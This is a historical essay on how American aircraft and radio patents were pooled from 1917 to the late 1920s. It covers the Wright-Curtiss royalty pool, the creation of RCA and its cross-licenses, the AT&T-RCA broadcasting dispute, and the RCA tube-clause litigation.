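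Under the pool's agreement, if the government ordered one company's design from another company, the designer received 1 percent of the purchase price, up to $50,000 for each model. The members later dropped this rule. They could license their patents to outsiders, but not on better terms than members received. A company that left had to keep its existing patents in the pool, so no member could wait until the others depended on an invention and then withdraw it.

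### Patents that did not exist yet

Royalties for the Wright and Curtiss patents settled the old dispute. To prevent new disputes, members agreed to put any aircraft patents they later obtained into the pool, normally without payment.

An owner could ask for a royalty if the invention did something new to aviation, departed radically from earlier practice, or made practical for the first time something the industry had wanted but could not use. An owner could also ask for one after spending enough on buying or developing the invention to justify payment. Bittlingmayer thinks the members were trying to set a stricter standard than the Patent Office did.

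Three arbitrators decided whether a patent qualified for payment, and how much. The association's directors chose one, the member seeking payment chose another, and those two chose the third. No one could appeal to a court. A member with a valuable new patent could therefore seek payment but no longer threaten to shut down another member's factory.

The arbitrators refused most of the claims they decided. By 1935 the pool contained 750 patents, and members had taken 159 of them to arbitration since 1929. The arbitrators awarded cash for 51 and refused payment for 87, and the other 21 were apparently still undecided. Owners won 37 percent of the decided cases, and about one in 15 of the pool's patents earned an award in those years. The refusals do not show whether the inventions were minor, because the association chose one of the arbitrators and its other members would have had to pay any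 award.

The manufacturers also gave three trustees control of the association for its first five years. Crisp represented Wright-Martin and Curtiss, Albert Flint represented the other members, and Joseph Ames, a physics professor, was the neutral third. Ames was also a member of NACA, the committee that had proposed the pool, so if the two industry trustees disagreed, a government adviser had the deciding vote.

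### The "air trust"

Newspapers began attacking the association as an "aircraft trust" in August 1917, within weeks of its founding. The US attorney general investigated and cleared it in October. Three patent lawyers then examined the agreement for the Bureau of Aircraft Production and concluded that the Wright and Curtiss patents were valid and that the two companies were entitled to their royalties.

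The public remained angry about the $200, and the navy used this anger to renegotiate. The Secretary of the Navy reminded the association that Congress had provided $1 million for a compulsory purchase. In April 1918 the members agreed to halve the royalties on the two main patents, which cut Wright-Martin's share to $67.50 per aircraft and Curtiss's to $20. The association's yearbook describes the reduction as the association's contribution to economy and leaves out the threat. In return, the war and navy departments promised to pay the reduced royalty on aircraft they built themselves or bought from companies outside the pool.

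They did not keep that promise. After the war the government gave work to non-members and failed to pay the royalties, so the association sued. It won in 1933, ten years after the Wright patent expired.

American factories built 13,943 aircraft under the agreement by the end of 1918. Quarterly output rose from 462 to 4,194 over 18 months, which the association counted as a success. Critics pointed to how much the government had spent and how few American aircraft had reached the front. NASA's *Model Research* (2024), a history of NACA, calls the agreement the committee's greatest wartime contribution, but adds that charges of mismanagement after the war damaged the reputations of both the committee and the industry.

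The conference paper *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma* names three persistent critics outside the pool: the inventor James Martin, the magazine publisher Henry Woodhouse and Augustus Herring, Curtiss's partner from 1909. A court dismissed Martin's antitrust suit. A commission under Charles Evans Hughes, a former Supreme Court justice, cleared the association, as did a congressional committee in the 1920s. In 1935 a federal aviation commission called the agreement "the very antithesis of monopoly". Frank Russell, the association's first president, counted at least 20 investigations between 1917 and 1935.

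So many acquittals are good evidence that the pool did not exclude qualified manufacturers or fix the price of aircraft. They are weaker evidence that the government got a fair price for the patents, because it had helped to set that price and had an interest in defending it.

By 1933 members had paid $4.36 million in royalties, according to figures that Russell gave Congress. Wright-Martin and Curtiss, with their successors, had received $2 million each, and other patent owners had shared $360,000. The two main recipients had merged in 1929 to form Curtiss-Wright.

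The $2 million for the Wright patent is hard to reconcile with the reduced royalty. At $67.50 per aircraft, Wright-Martin would have needed royalties on nearly 30,000 aircraft to earn that much before 1923, about twice the industry's wartime output. Even the original $135 royalty would have brought in $1.88 million on the 13,943 wartime aircraft. Either the reduction applied to fewer aircraft than the accounts suggest, or Russell's total includes other payments.

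### A shield against British aircraft

The pool settled patent disputes among American manufacturers, but its members could still use their patents against importers. This became important as soon as the war ended, because the British government owned thousands of aircraft it no longer needed. American tariffs would not keep them out, since customs officers charged duty on what the importer had paid, which was very little.

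Curtiss was the first to try to use its patents to stop sales of imported surplus aircraft, and it lost. In January 1919 a New York company bought 350 surplus JN-4 training aircraft in Canada, where a government-owned factory had built them from a Curtiss design. The company offered them for about $2,275 each, while Curtiss was selling its own reconditioned JN-4s for an average of $5,000. Curtiss sued in May for infringement of 13 patents. A federal judge dismissed the case in July because in 1916 Curtiss had sold the British government the right to build the aircraft without forbidding their export to the United States. Anyone who bought one also acquired the right to resell it.

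The next wave could have been much larger. In March 1920 a company managed by the British aircraft maker Frederick Handley Page bought Britain's surplus of roughly 10,000 aircraft and 35,000 engines. It paid £1 million, about 1 percent of their production cost, and promised the government half the proceeds from sales. American manufacturers asked Congress for an emergency tariff, arguing that the country would need their factories in another war. The House passed a bill in June, but the Senate adjourned without voting on it.

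Wright Aeronautical, the successor to Wright-Martin, turned to the courts instead. Its president, George Houston, relied on the Wrights' having obtained separate British and American patents. The British government had bought full rights to the British patent in 1916 for £15,000, but no rights to the American one. A British aircraft that was legal in Britain could therefore infringe the American patent when it reached the United States.

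In May 1920 a judge in Brooklyn temporarily stopped the Interallied Aircraft Corporation from selling imported Avro aircraft, and in June he ruled for Wright Aeronautical. The importer settled for $8,400, or $300 for each of the 28 Avros it had already sold. It also agreed to pay $300 for each of the 52 still in stock and to import no more. The charge was 50% more than the $200 that American manufacturers had agreed to pay in 1917, and all of it went to Wright Aeronautical. Importers of Bristol, Farman and Italian aircraft agreed to pay the same.

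A second court forbade a planned airline from infringing the patent, although it had not yet acquired any of the 3,000 British aircraft it had talked of buying. Wright Aeronautical then sued Handley Page and the surplus company, and won a permanent injunction in April 1921. Some British aircraft had already spread across the country, but the injunctions blocked further imports without a license.

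In September 1922 Congress put a 30 percent duty on imported aircraft, calculated on what a similar aircraft cost in the United States. The Wright patent expired eight months later. If the government had condemned the patent for civil as well as military use in 1917, Wright Aeronautical could not have used it to keep out surplus aircraft. Buyers paid for this protection, and many of them were former military pilots who wanted cheap aircraft to start flying businesses. They had no part in the agreement that left the patent in private hands.

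### Who controlled the industry afterwards

Curtiss gained more than any other private company. In 1914 an appeals court had found that it infringed the Wright patent, the most important in the industry. Three years later it no longer faced any claim for damages, could use the Wright invention freely, and collected a royalty from its competitors. Curtiss was already the military's main American supplier, so removing the legal risk was worth more to it than to a company with few orders.

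If Russell's total is right, Wright-Martin's patent earned at least four times what the investors had paid for it. But they had also bought the power to decide who could build aircraft in the United States and on what terms. They gave up most of that power in exchange for a capped royalty, keeping it only over imports and manufacturers outside the pool.

The pool gave smaller manufacturers the right to use every important structural patent without fear of a lawsuit from another member, for less than separate licenses would have cost. As part of the deal, they had to share their own future inventions. A small company that designed a better wing usually had to let Curtiss use it for free, although it could use Curtiss's improvements in return.

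Independent inventors had the weakest position. According to the yearbook, any reputable manufacturer engaged in government aircraft work could join, but this did not help an inventor without a factory. Selling a patent to a member was also difficult. The buyer would have to share the patent with all its competitors and could charge them only if the arbitrators agreed, so it had little reason to pay the inventor much.

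The government gained the most control over price and entry. Mowery (2015), in *Breakthrough innovations in aircraft and the intellectual property system, 1900-1975*, attributes the pool to pressure from the armed services, and the low royalty shows how effective that pressure was. An article published by Oxford University Press (2014) puts the Wright royalty at about 1 percent of an aircraft's price, when Congress regarded 5 percent as fair for a single enemy-owned patent. Six months after the owners accepted the lower rate, officials were pressing them to halve it.

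The military accounted for 99.8 percent of American aircraft sales in 1918, so the right to use the pool's patents was worth little to a company without a military contract. Within days of the armistice, the government cancelled $100 million in contracts for aircraft and parts. By 1922 the industry was building only 263 aircraft a year, although pool members could still use the patents as freely as they had during the war.

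## How did the main radio patents come under one group of companies?

One group of companies gained control of the main American radio patents between 1919 and 1921. General Electric bought out the British-controlled company that dominated American wireless and used its assets to form the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). General Electric and RCA then exchanged licenses with their strongest rivals. The navy pressed the companies to settle, as it had pressed the aircraft makers in 1917. But Congress had not authorised anyone to take the radio patents, so the companies could set terms that suited them. They divided the radio business among themselves instead of opening it to every manufacturer.

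### A tube that neither owner could make

A radio receiver has to turn the rapidly alternating current from an antenna into a current that headphones can respond to. The British engineer John Ambrose Fleming did this with a glass tube containing a heated filament and a metal plate. Current could flow through it in only one direction, so he called it a valve. The Marconi Wireless Telegraph Company of America (American Marconi) held the American rights to the valve.

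In 1906 the American inventor Lee de Forest added a third element to the two-element vacuum tube, a wire grid between the filament and the plate. A small voltage on the grid controlled a much larger current to the plate, so the tube could strengthen a faint signal. Engineers later used this three-element tube, the triode, to generate radio waves as well as receive them.

Few people saw the triode's value at first. In 1912, the government charged de Forest and his associates with mail fraud for the way they had sold company stock (Maclaurin, 1949, *Invention and Innovation in the Radio Industry*). The prosecutor called the triode "a strange device like an incandescent lamp" and said it had proved worthless. The court cleared de Forest. AT&T, the parent company of the Bell telephone system, needed an amplifier for long-distance calls and bought the telephone rights to the triode for $50,000.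 It bought the radio rights for $90,000 in 1914 and more of de Forest's patents for $250,000 in 1917. De Forest kept a limited right to make tubes for amateurs and experimenters.

AT&T's physicist Harold Arnold made the triode dependable by pumping out nearly all the gas left inside it. By mid-1913 his filaments lasted 1,000 hours in the laboratory, compared with about 50 hours in de Forest's tubes. Irving Langmuir at General Electric had independently concluded that the gas should be removed, so both companies claimed patents on the improved tube.

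American Marconi sued de Forest, arguing that the triode infringed Fleming's patent, and de Forest countersued. In September 1916 a federal court ruled for both. The triode combined Fleming's filament and plate with de Forest's grid, so neither side could make it without the other's permission, and a third manufacturer would have needed permission from both.

The circuits used with the tube were also in dispute. Between 1912 and 1926 General Electric and AT&T fought 20 important interferences, which are Patent Office proceedings to decide who invented something first. One concerned the feedback circuit, which returns part of a tube's output to its input. With a little feedback the tube amplifies a signal many times, and with more it generates radio waves. Langmuir, de Forest, the independent New York inventor Edwin Armstrong and the German engineer Alexander Meissner all claimed the circuit.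 The government had seized Meissner's American patent during the war. The Supreme Court finally decided for de Forest in 1934.

### How the navy protected its suppliers

The navy, the largest American user of radio, had been trying for years to stay out of patent disputes. Its contracts made suppliers responsible for any patent claims. In 1911 the head of its radio division told one manufacturer that he would keep buying what he needed until the Justice Department or some other authority told him to stop. By 1913 only seven firms were selling it radio equipment, according to Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*. Several supplied only certain parts, some because they lacked the patents for the rest.

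Congress had passed a law on June 25, 1910, that let patent owners sue for reasonable compensation when the government used their inventions without permission. They sued in the Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the United States. The law left unclear whether an owner could still sue the company that had made the equipment.

In September 1915, American Marconi sought an injunction against Emil Simon, who was supplying the navy with radio sets. Simon argued that any claim should be brought against the government. The trial judge and the appeals court agreed, and other manufacturers, believing they were safe, began building sets to the navy's designs. On March 4, 1918, while the country was at war, the Supreme Court reversed the decision, exposing these manufacturers to lawsuits over equipment they had already delivered.

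The manufacturers threatened to stop production. On March 29 Franklin Roosevelt, then Acting Secretary of the Navy, wrote to de Forest's company accepting, on the government's behalf, some of the responsibility for patent claims. He was prepared to send similar letters to other contractors. The 1910 law had covered inventions "used by the United States". On July 1, 1918, Congress extended this to inventions "used or manufactured by or for the United States". A patent owner's remedy in all these cases was now to sue the government for "reasonable and entire compensation".

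This rule is still in force as section 1498 of title 28 of the United States Code. If a manufacturer builds a patented radio for the navy without a license, the patent owner can sue only the government, and only for money, so no injunction can stop the manufacturer's deliveries. The protection covers only work for the government, so a manufacturer that sold the same radio to a shipping company could still face an injunction.

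After the war, a board of Navy, Army and Justice Department representatives worked out what the government owed. It examined 1,400 contracts for radio equipment that had cost $40.4 million. Seven companies claimed a total of $14.86 million, and 17 others asked for payment without naming a sum. American Marconi first listed 350 patents it said the government had infringed, but cut the list to four once it understood how the board would judge them.

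In May 1921 the board recommended awards totaling $2.87 million, about 7 percent of what the equipment had cost. American Marconi was to receive $1.25 million of this. Congress declined to pay the awards because it thought such claims belonged in the Court of Claims, where the owners eventually settled most of them. The patent owners had lost the power to stop production but could still expect substantial payment.

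### The alternator and the Marconi order

The other crucial invention was the Alexanderson alternator, a transmitter that Ernst Alexanderson had developed at General Electric. Marconi's stations had long used sparks, which sent out radio energy in bursts, but the alternator, a large rotating machine, produced a continuous wave. During the war the navy had a 200-kilowatt alternator installed at American Marconi's station in New Brunswick, New Jersey, and it carried most of the radio traffic to Europe.

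British Marconi, which controlled American Marconi, had been trying to buy alternators since 1915. In *The Continuous Wave*, Aitken (1985) used the papers of Owen Young, the General Electric executive who led the company's negotiations, and found that by 1917 General Electric was refusing an exclusive license and insisting on a royalty on the messages its machines would carry, which Marconi would not pay. This complicates the usual account, given in the *Report on Chain Broadcasting* (1941) by the FCC, the US communications regulator, that General Electric was about to sell Marconi exclusive rights in 1919.

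General Electric wanted royalties partly because it didn't trust Marconi to use the alternator vigorously. In October 1917 one of its consulting engineers wrote from London urging the company to keep control of the machine. After returning in January 1918, he explained that Marconi had bought its more enterprising competitors in Britain and then stopped developing their systems. A royalty would have given General Electric a continuing share of the income and a reason to check how Marconi used the machines.

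General Electric and Marconi resumed talks in February 1919. Marconi offered $3.05 million for 24 alternators, 14 for the American company and ten for the British one. General Electric asked for a royalty of 7.5 percent of each station's revenue, then lowered it to 5 percent. Marconi rejected both and offered an extra $1 million instead. The terms under discussion did not include an explicit exclusive license, but the order would have filled General Electric's factory until at least the summer of 1921, so for more than two years no one else could have bought an alternator.

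In 1919, Commander Stanford Hooper, who ran the navy's radio division, worried that no other company could catch up with Marconi once it had the machines in service, according to his account in Radio Broadcast (1922), a magazine for radio enthusiasts. American investors would then have had little reason to finance a competitor.

### What the navy asked for

Josephus Daniels, the Secretary of the Navy, wanted the government to own the radio business. The navy had taken over commercial stations when the United States entered the war. In 1918 it also bought the patents and stations of the Federal Telegraph Company, which made a competing transmitter, and most of American Marconi's stations. According to White's *Big Business and Radio (1915-1922)*, Congress learned of the purchases late and ordered the navy to return the stations.

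A bill to make the navy's monopoly permanent reached Congress in November 1918. The press, the public and many members of Congress opposed it, and the House committee set it aside on January 16, 1919, as Merrill recounts in *Radio Corporation of America (RCA) Origin and the Navy*. Daniels tried again in July by writing to the leaders of both houses, but by then his own officers were working on a different plan.

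Hooper and Rear Admiral William Bullard, the new Director of Naval Communications, wanted a private company under American control. They met Young and other General Electric executives in New York on April 7 and 8, 1919. Bullard argued that selling the alternators would give control of world communications to Britain, which already dominated the undersea cables. The directors replied that they had to recover what they had spent on the alternator and that no American company could buy it. They nevertheless voted to end the talks with Marconi.

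President Wilson's role in this is uncertain. Young later recalled that Bullard had brought a message from the president, who believed that shipping, petroleum and communications would decide a country's influence. Britain led in shipping and the United States in petroleum, and radio gave the Americans a chance to catch up in communications. Wilson's doctor testified in 1929 that the president had asked to be reminded about a message for Young, but by then both Wilson and Bullard were dead. Bullard wrote in 1923 that he heard officially about the sale a few days after starting work in Washington and immediately tried to stop it.

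The patriotic version of the story also leaves out General Electric's commercial position. Its talks with Marconi had been stuck on royalties since 1917, so the navy was asking it to give up a deal it had not managed to close. Still, giving up the deal left the company with an alternator that had cost more than $1 million to develop and had no obvious buyer. Within days Young was in Washington asking what to do with it. Someone at the meeting, probably Hooper, suggested that General Electric set up its own company to operate the alternators.

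Young agreed on condition that the government grant the company a monopoly. By May 30, naval officers and General Electric's patent lawyer had drafted an agreement. Under the draft, the navy would urge Congress to give the new company sole rights to long-distance radio in the United States. The navy would also help the company acquire patents, and a senior officer would attend its board meetings. In return, according to Howeth, the company was to license its patents freely to reputable manufacturers.

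Daniels would not sign. He said he had the authority but wanted to consult the cabinet and Congress first, because the plan appeared to create a monopoly. General Electric decided to go ahead without him.

The navy had failed to get either government ownership or a chartered company. The second failure mattered more to other manufacturers, because the charter plan had made open licensing a condition of the monopoly. General Electric could now assemble the patents without that obligation.

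### Buying out American Marconi

A new American company would have had to compete with American Marconi, which already had the stations and the trained staff. Hooper had told Edward Nally, the company's manager, that the navy did not blame its American directors but wanted foreign control to end. The United States Shipping Board had also put pressure on the company early in 1919 by refusing to let it equip the board's ships unless it could swear that Americans owned more than half its stock, which it could not do.

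Nally and General Electric's patent lawyer, Albert Davis, sailed to England that summer. The directors of British Marconi were reluctant to sell, but they feared that Congress might ban foreign control of radio stations in the United States. On September 5 they sold General Electric 364,826 shares of American Marconi. Merrill gives the price as $3.5 million, or about $9.60 a share.

RCA was formed on October 17, 1919, and took over American Marconi's business on November 20. It acquired the company's stations and its patents, including Fleming's. According to one account, little changed for the staff. Young became chairman of the board and Nally president, and David Sarnoff, another American Marconi executive, became commercial manager.

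General Electric received 2 million shares of RCA common stock and 135,174 preferred shares. Shareholders of American Marconi received 2 million common shares and were to get up to 2 million preferred shares, depending on an appraisal of that company's assets. RCA's articles of incorporation required its directors and officers to be American citizens and limited foreigners to 20 percent of the voting stock. At RCA's invitation, Wilson approved Bullard as the government's representative at its board meetings.

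On the day of its founding, RCA signed a cross-license with General Electric that was to run until 1945. Each company could use the other's radio patents without payment. RCA became the only American seller of General Electric's radio equipment and promised not to manufacture any itself. General Electric bought the old American Marconi factory in New Jersey for $500,000.

### AT&T brings the other half of the tube

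RCA now had Fleming's patent, but AT&T still had de Forest's. Wartime manufacturers had made triodes under the government's protection, which ended when their government orders did. De Forest and American Marconi got around the deadlock themselves. A lamp manufacturer named Moorhead assembled the tubes for de Forest, who passed them to Marconi to sell. The first order was for 150,000 tubes. Quarrels soon ended the arrangement, but it is hard to reconcile with Young's later claim that the industry had been in "a complete stalemate".

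In January 1920 Rear Admiral Arthur Hepburn, of the navy's engineering bureau, wrote to General Electric and AT&T, appealing to them to settle "for the good of the public." Merchant ships were beginning to use continuous-wave transmitters, he argued, and only a vacuum tube could receive those signals satisfactorily. If ships could not buy tubes, they might not hear one another's distress calls.

The two companies signed on July 1, 1920, and extended the agreement the same day to RCA and to Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary. They gave each other royalty-free use of all their present and future radio patents for ten years. AT&T also bought 500,000 common and 500,000 preferred shares of RCA for $2.5 million.

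AT&T and General Electric did, however, limit how each could use the patents. Field-of-use restrictions reserved telegraphy and telephony by wire for AT&T, along with certain kinds of radio telephony that connected to its network. General Electric received wireless telegraphy and the exclusive right to make and sell wireless telephones "for amateur purposes". A triode therefore fell into AT&T's field if it amplified a call on a long-distance telephone line, and into General Electric's if it received telegraph signals on a ship.

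The settlement made it legal to manufacture triodes for the public, but only General Electric could make them and only RCA could sell them. RCA ended its arrangement to buy tubes from de Forest. The navy had asked for tubes to be available to all ships, but RCA then refused to supply competing radio operators, or shipowners who did not use its equipment or maintenance service.

Hooper complained to Young in December 1920 that a few people at RCA were determined to exercise a monopoly, and Young asked him to be patient. In April 1921, the navy's engineering bureau warned General Electric and AT&T that their agreement might appear to have furthered a monopoly instead of breaking one. RCA began letting competing ship stations use its tubes in 1922, under strict conditions.

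RCA also wanted a license to the government's patents, more than 140 of them, including those seized from German owners. The navy was willing to license them to any American company that would license its own patents to the government in return. RCA, which the navy had helped to create, refused, so the navy did not get rights to RCA's patents.

### Westinghouse buys a bargaining position

Westinghouse, General Electric's chief rival in electrical equipment, had made radios for the Allies during the war but held few important radio patents. In May 1920 it agreed to buy into the International Radio Telegraph Company, which owned the patents of the inventor Reginald Fessenden. The most useful patent covered heterodyne reception, which makes a continuous wave audible by mixing it with a second wave generated in the receiver. If the signal arrives at 100,000 cycles a second and the receiver adds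 a wave of 101,000, the difference of 1,000 cycles produces a steady tone in the headphones.

Westinghouse planned to compete with RCA in transatlantic radio, but it needed foreign stations to exchange messages with. It sent International's president, Samuel Kintner, to Europe to make agreements with them, but he found that Young had already signed up most of the stations for RCA.

In October 1920 Westinghouse took an option on Armstrong's inventions, including his claim to the feedback circuit, and it bought them a month later for $335,000. It promised Armstrong more if he won the dispute over feedback with de Forest; Howeth gives the extra sum as $100,000 and Maclaurin as $200,000. General Electric had wanted the same patents, but its lawyer was out of town and unreachable when Westinghouse made its offer. Armstrong's lawyer accepted quickly because he feared that the two companies would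 join forces instead of bidding against each other.

They joined forces eight months later. On June 30, 1921, RCA bought International and gave International's stockholders, including Westinghouse, 1 million common and 1 million preferred shares. Westinghouse exchanged licenses with RCA and AT&T, and RCA agreed to buy 40 percent of its radio equipment from Westinghouse and 60 percent from General Electric. Young had promised Hooper that he would ask for the government's agreement before bringing Westinghouse in, but he did not.

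The United Fruit Company had joined the group on March 7, 1921, through limited cross-licenses with General Electric and RCA. It shipped bananas from Central America and had taken up radio early to coordinate its ships and ports before the fruit spoiled. It also owned Wireless Specialty Apparatus, which held Greenleaf Pickard's patents on crystal detectors, a simple alternative to the tube in receivers. The navy had bought most of its receivers from Wireless Specialty since 1908. General Electric bought half of Wireless Specialty from United Fruit in February 1921, shortly before the cross-licenses.

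### A market for each company

By the summer of 1921 the main members of the radio group had the following positions:

| Company | Main patents it brought | RCA shares received | Its market |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Electric | Alternator, improved tubes | 2,000,000 common, 135,174 preferred | Making 60 percent of the equipment RCA sold |
| American Marconi's shareholders | Fleming's tube | 2,000,000 common, up to 2,000,000 preferred | None; RCA took over the business |
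| AT&T | De Forest's tube | 500,000 common, 500,000 preferred | Telephone and telegraph lines, broadcasting transmitters |
| Westinghouse and International's other stockholders | Heterodyne, Armstrong's circuits | 1,000,000 common, 1,000,000 preferred | Making 40 percent of the equipment RCA sold |

RCA itself handled international messages, communication with ships and the sale of receivers and tubes. Of the 5.5 million common shares in the table, General Electric received 36 percent directly, and its American Marconi shares entitled it to more. United Fruit's holding was comparatively small.

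Congress asked for an investigation in 1923, and the Federal Trade Commission's report on the radio industry (1924) counted about 2,000 patents under RCA's control. Howeth, citing the report, dates that total to early 1921, but Westinghouse did not bring in Armstrong's patents until that June, so a later date is more likely. The total is also a poor measure of the group's power, since a few patents on the tube and its circuits would have been enough to stop a competitor. The commission found that RCA had "practically no competition in the radio communication field", as Maclaurin quotes it. General Electric's president, Gerard Swope, replied that the company had been "induced to take the lead" to free American radio from foreign control, according to the newspaper article *A Short History of Radio*.

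Swope had a point about RCA's origins, since the navy had wanted a single strong American company for international messages. But that goal did not require one group to also control receivers and tubes in the United States. Hooper, who had done more than anyone else in the navy to create RCA, told the statesman Elihu Root in December 1921 that monopoly was "a very bad thing" and that the country needed a second company in long-distance radio.

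The radio agreements resembled the Bell and Western Union settlement of 1879 more than the aircraft pool. The aircraft makers had shared the same rights and admitted newcomers, whereas the radio companies gave one another exclusive rights to separate markets, and a new manufacturer had no comparable way to join. Both groups shared future patents. This made an aircraft company's new invention available to all its competitors in the pool, while a new radio invention strengthened each partner in its own market. A critic in the magazine Radio Age objected in 1927 to the sharing of "all future inventions" because almost any new radio invention would compete with an existing one.

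RCA divided the world in a similar way with foreign companies. Under agreements that were to last until 1945, RCA and British Marconi each received exclusive use of the other's patents in its own territory. RCA made similar arrangements with the leading French and German companies in 1921. The four also formed a joint company for South America, with equal shares and an American chairman who could veto decisions that he thought unfair to a minority. The navy succeeded in ending British control of American radio, but American customers still could not turn to a British manufacturer if RCA's prices were too high.

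The companies had drawn up these boundaries for a business that mainly sent telegraph messages to ships and across oceans. Westinghouse began regular broadcasts from its Pittsburgh station, KDKA, in November 1920, four months after General Electric and AT&T signed their agreement. RCA's sales of radio equipment rose from $1.5 million in 1921 to $11.3 million in 1922 and about $50 million in 1924. The 1920 agreement had given General Electric the rights to wireless telephones for "amateur purposes", and the partners had to decide whether that covered a family listening to a concert at home.

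## How was the radio group's control broken up?

The radio companies were fighting each other over broadcasting before the government intervened. Their agreements of 1920 and 1921 left unclear who could sell receivers to families, build transmitters for new stations or charge for airtime. AT&T fought RCA and its partners over these questions until 1926, when AT&T left broadcasting. By then, rival manufacturers and the government were also attacking the group, and in 1932 a consent decree separated RCA from General Electric and Westinghouse. RCA kept its right to license the patents, and its licensing power lasted until a second decree in 1958.

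### A contract written for ships

By May 1, 1922, the United States had 218 licensed broadcasting stations. At first the radio companies thought the new business would be easy to divide, with transmitters going to AT&T and receivers to RCA and its manufacturers. *Big Business and Radio* (Archer, 1939) reports that General Electric and Westinghouse sent AT&T their transmitter orders for more than two years. Archer used company files that no historian had seen before. He also had help from RCA's David Sarnoff, whom he openly admires, so the book is more reliable on what the documents contain than on who deserves the credit.

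AT&T's station in New York, WEAF, received its license in June 1922 and sold the first advertising time that August. AT&T claimed that the 1920 agreement gave it the sole right to sell commercial transmitters, and therefore the sole right to charge for airtime. According to the FCC, AT&T's standard contract barred stations that bought its transmitters from operating for profit. AT&T also generally refused its telephone lines to stations that had no license under its patents. RCA had to connect its stations with telegraph wires, which worked much less well. In March 1925 AT&T broadcast President Calvin Coolidge's inauguration over 22 stations, while RCA broadcast it over four.

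RCA's advantage was in receivers, which by 1924 were bringing in more than $4 million a month. That April, Sarnoff heard that AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, had offered the White House a receiver just as RCA was about to install one of its own. If AT&T entered this market in earnest, RCA would have a competitor with all the same patents.

### The arbitration and AT&T's exit

The two sides had agreed to let one arbitrator, Roland Boyden, settle the contract's meaning without appeal. Private hearings began in May 1924. Much of the argument concerned a few phrases that the lawyers had written before regular broadcasting existed.

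The contract allowed AT&T to make receivers "for direct use in connection with" its transmitters. AT&T's lawyers argued that this covered a family listening to its station WEAF, and that General Electric could sell receivers only for programs from stations on its own side. Frederick Fish, RCA's lawyer, replied that no one could limit which stations a buyer listened to. He also made a weak argument that nearly every listener was an "amateur" and so belonged to the market that the contract had reserved for General Electric.

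Boyden's draft decision of November 1924 gave RCA's side most of what it wanted. Only that side could sell receivers to the public, and it could also charge for airtime. Boyden held that "direct use" meant a transmitter and receiver working together, as in an ordinary telephone. He rejected Fish's definition of an amateur, but RCA no longer needed it.

The decision also exposed a gap in the contract. Each side held patents needed for a broadcasting transmitter, but neither had a license to sell one under the other's patents. On a strict reading of the contract, no one could legally sell a transmitter to a new independent station. RCA's chief patent attorney, Ira Adams, admitted in a memo that the parties had not foreseen the demand for transmitters.

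AT&T then asked John W. Davis, the Democratic candidate for president in 1924, whether the contract was legal as Boyden read it. Davis answered in March 1925 that, on that reading, the clause keeping AT&T from selling receivers was void under the Sherman Act, the main federal law against agreements that restrain trade, but the rest of the contract could stand. He gave the example of a patented loom. Its owner can license it to a linen maker on condition that the linen maker does not use it to weave wool, but if the linen maker must also promise not to make wool on any other machine, the agreement restricts trade beyond the patent. Davis thought Boyden's reading had the same effect, because it kept AT&T from selling even new receivers it invented itself.

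AT&T could now ignore the part of the decision it had lost. RCA could have sued, but a judge who agreed with Davis might also have questioned the other market divisions. Instead, the two sides negotiated for more than a year and signed new terms on July 1, 1926. RCA bought WEAF and AT&T's network for $1 million. AT&T promised to stay out of broadcasting for seven years or repay $800,000 of the price. It also agreed to supply lines for RCA's network, and RCA agreed to use only those lines when they were available.

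RCA put the stations into a new company, the National Broadcasting Company (NBC). RCA owned 50 percent of it, General Electric 30 percent and Westinghouse 20 percent. The FCC found that the purchase put the country's only two networks under RCA's control. The companies had settled their dispute over how the market was divided by agreeing on a new division, much as Bell and Western Union had done in 1879.

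### One license for every patent

RCA had less control over who made receivers. Hundreds of small manufacturers had ignored its patents during the boom, and there were too many to sue. Its hold on tubes had also weakened when the Fleming patent expired in 1922. RCA did sue 17 companies that Edwin Armstrong had licensed before Westinghouse bought his patents. According to Radio Broadcast, RCA argued that these companies had no right to make sets plainly intended for use with tubes.

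In 1927 RCA began licensing its larger competitors. Zenith signed in March, Crosley in May and Atwater Kent in August, and Philco followed in February 1928. Each received a package license covering every patent RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse owned or could license that was useful in a common type of receiver. A manufacturer could not pay only for the few patents it thought valid. It could build sets only at a named factory, and it could not transfer the license.

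Licensees paid a royalty on each set. EBSCO's *Antitrust Prosecution Forces RCA to Restructure* puts RCA's royalty income at about $7 million a year by the end of the 1920s. Until 1930, RCA kept 60 percent of the royalties and its two manufacturing partners received the rest, so all three earned money when a licensed competitor sold a radio.

By February 1928 RCA had 25 licensees. RCA estimated that it and its licensees accounted for up to 70 percent of the country's radio set sales, while its opponents put the figure at 95 percent. Both figures appear in *Lord v. Radio Corporation of America* (1928), a case about the license's most disputed term.

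### The tube clause

Clause 9 required a licensee to buy from RCA the tubes that made each new set "initially operative". The licensee could buy replacement tubes from anyone. But most owners replaced a worn-out tube with the same brand, so the company that supplied the first tubes also had an advantage in selling replacements.

The receiver of the insolvent De Forest Radio Company and several other tube makers sued RCA under the Clayton Act, an antitrust law that forbids selling goods on condition that the buyer avoid a competitor's goods, if this may substantially reduce competition. They did not try to overturn RCA's patents, and Radio Broadcast thought there were too many for that to work.

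RCA answered that it sold patented circuits and could choose the parts that went into them. It also pointed out that clause 9 did not forbid anyone to buy other tubes. The trial judge, Hugh Morris, considered how a manufacturer would actually behave. The license covered patents with probably hundreds of claims, and a set maker could not easily tell which of its models fell outside them all. Putting RCA tubes in every set was cheaper than risking a lawsuit. Morris ruled against RCA in February 1928.

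In September 1928, the appeals court agreed by two votes to one in *Radio Corporation v. Lord*. The majority held that the basic tube patent had expired and that RCA could not revive it by making the tube part of a patented circuit. Judge Joseph Buffington dissented, arguing that a tube inside the patented circuit was a different product from a tube sold separately, and that a patent owner could specify the materials for its own invention. RCA's lawyers included John W. Davis, who three years earlier had warned AT&T about contracts that went beyond a patent's scope.

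RCA had dropped the clause around July 1928, after about a year. At the final hearing it argued that the clause had done no harm, because its competitors had gained ground while it was in force. The sales figures in *Lord v. Radio Corporation of America* (1929) can be compared for the second half of each year:

| July to December | Clause 9 | RCA tubes | Independents' tubes (estimated) | RCA's share |
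|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | Not yet in force | 14.4 million | 8.0 million | 64% |
| 1927 | In force | 15.1 million | 9.8 million | 61% |
| 1928 | Dropped | 23.7 million | 22.4 million | 51% |

RCA's share fell while the clause was in force, but it fell about three times as far the following year. This fits the tube makers' complaint that the clause had held them back. The comparison is rough because the industry was switching from battery-powered to plug-in sets, and some independents were selling below cost to survive. Morris cited both reasons for discounting RCA's figures and made the injunction permanent in November 1929.

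### The government changes sides

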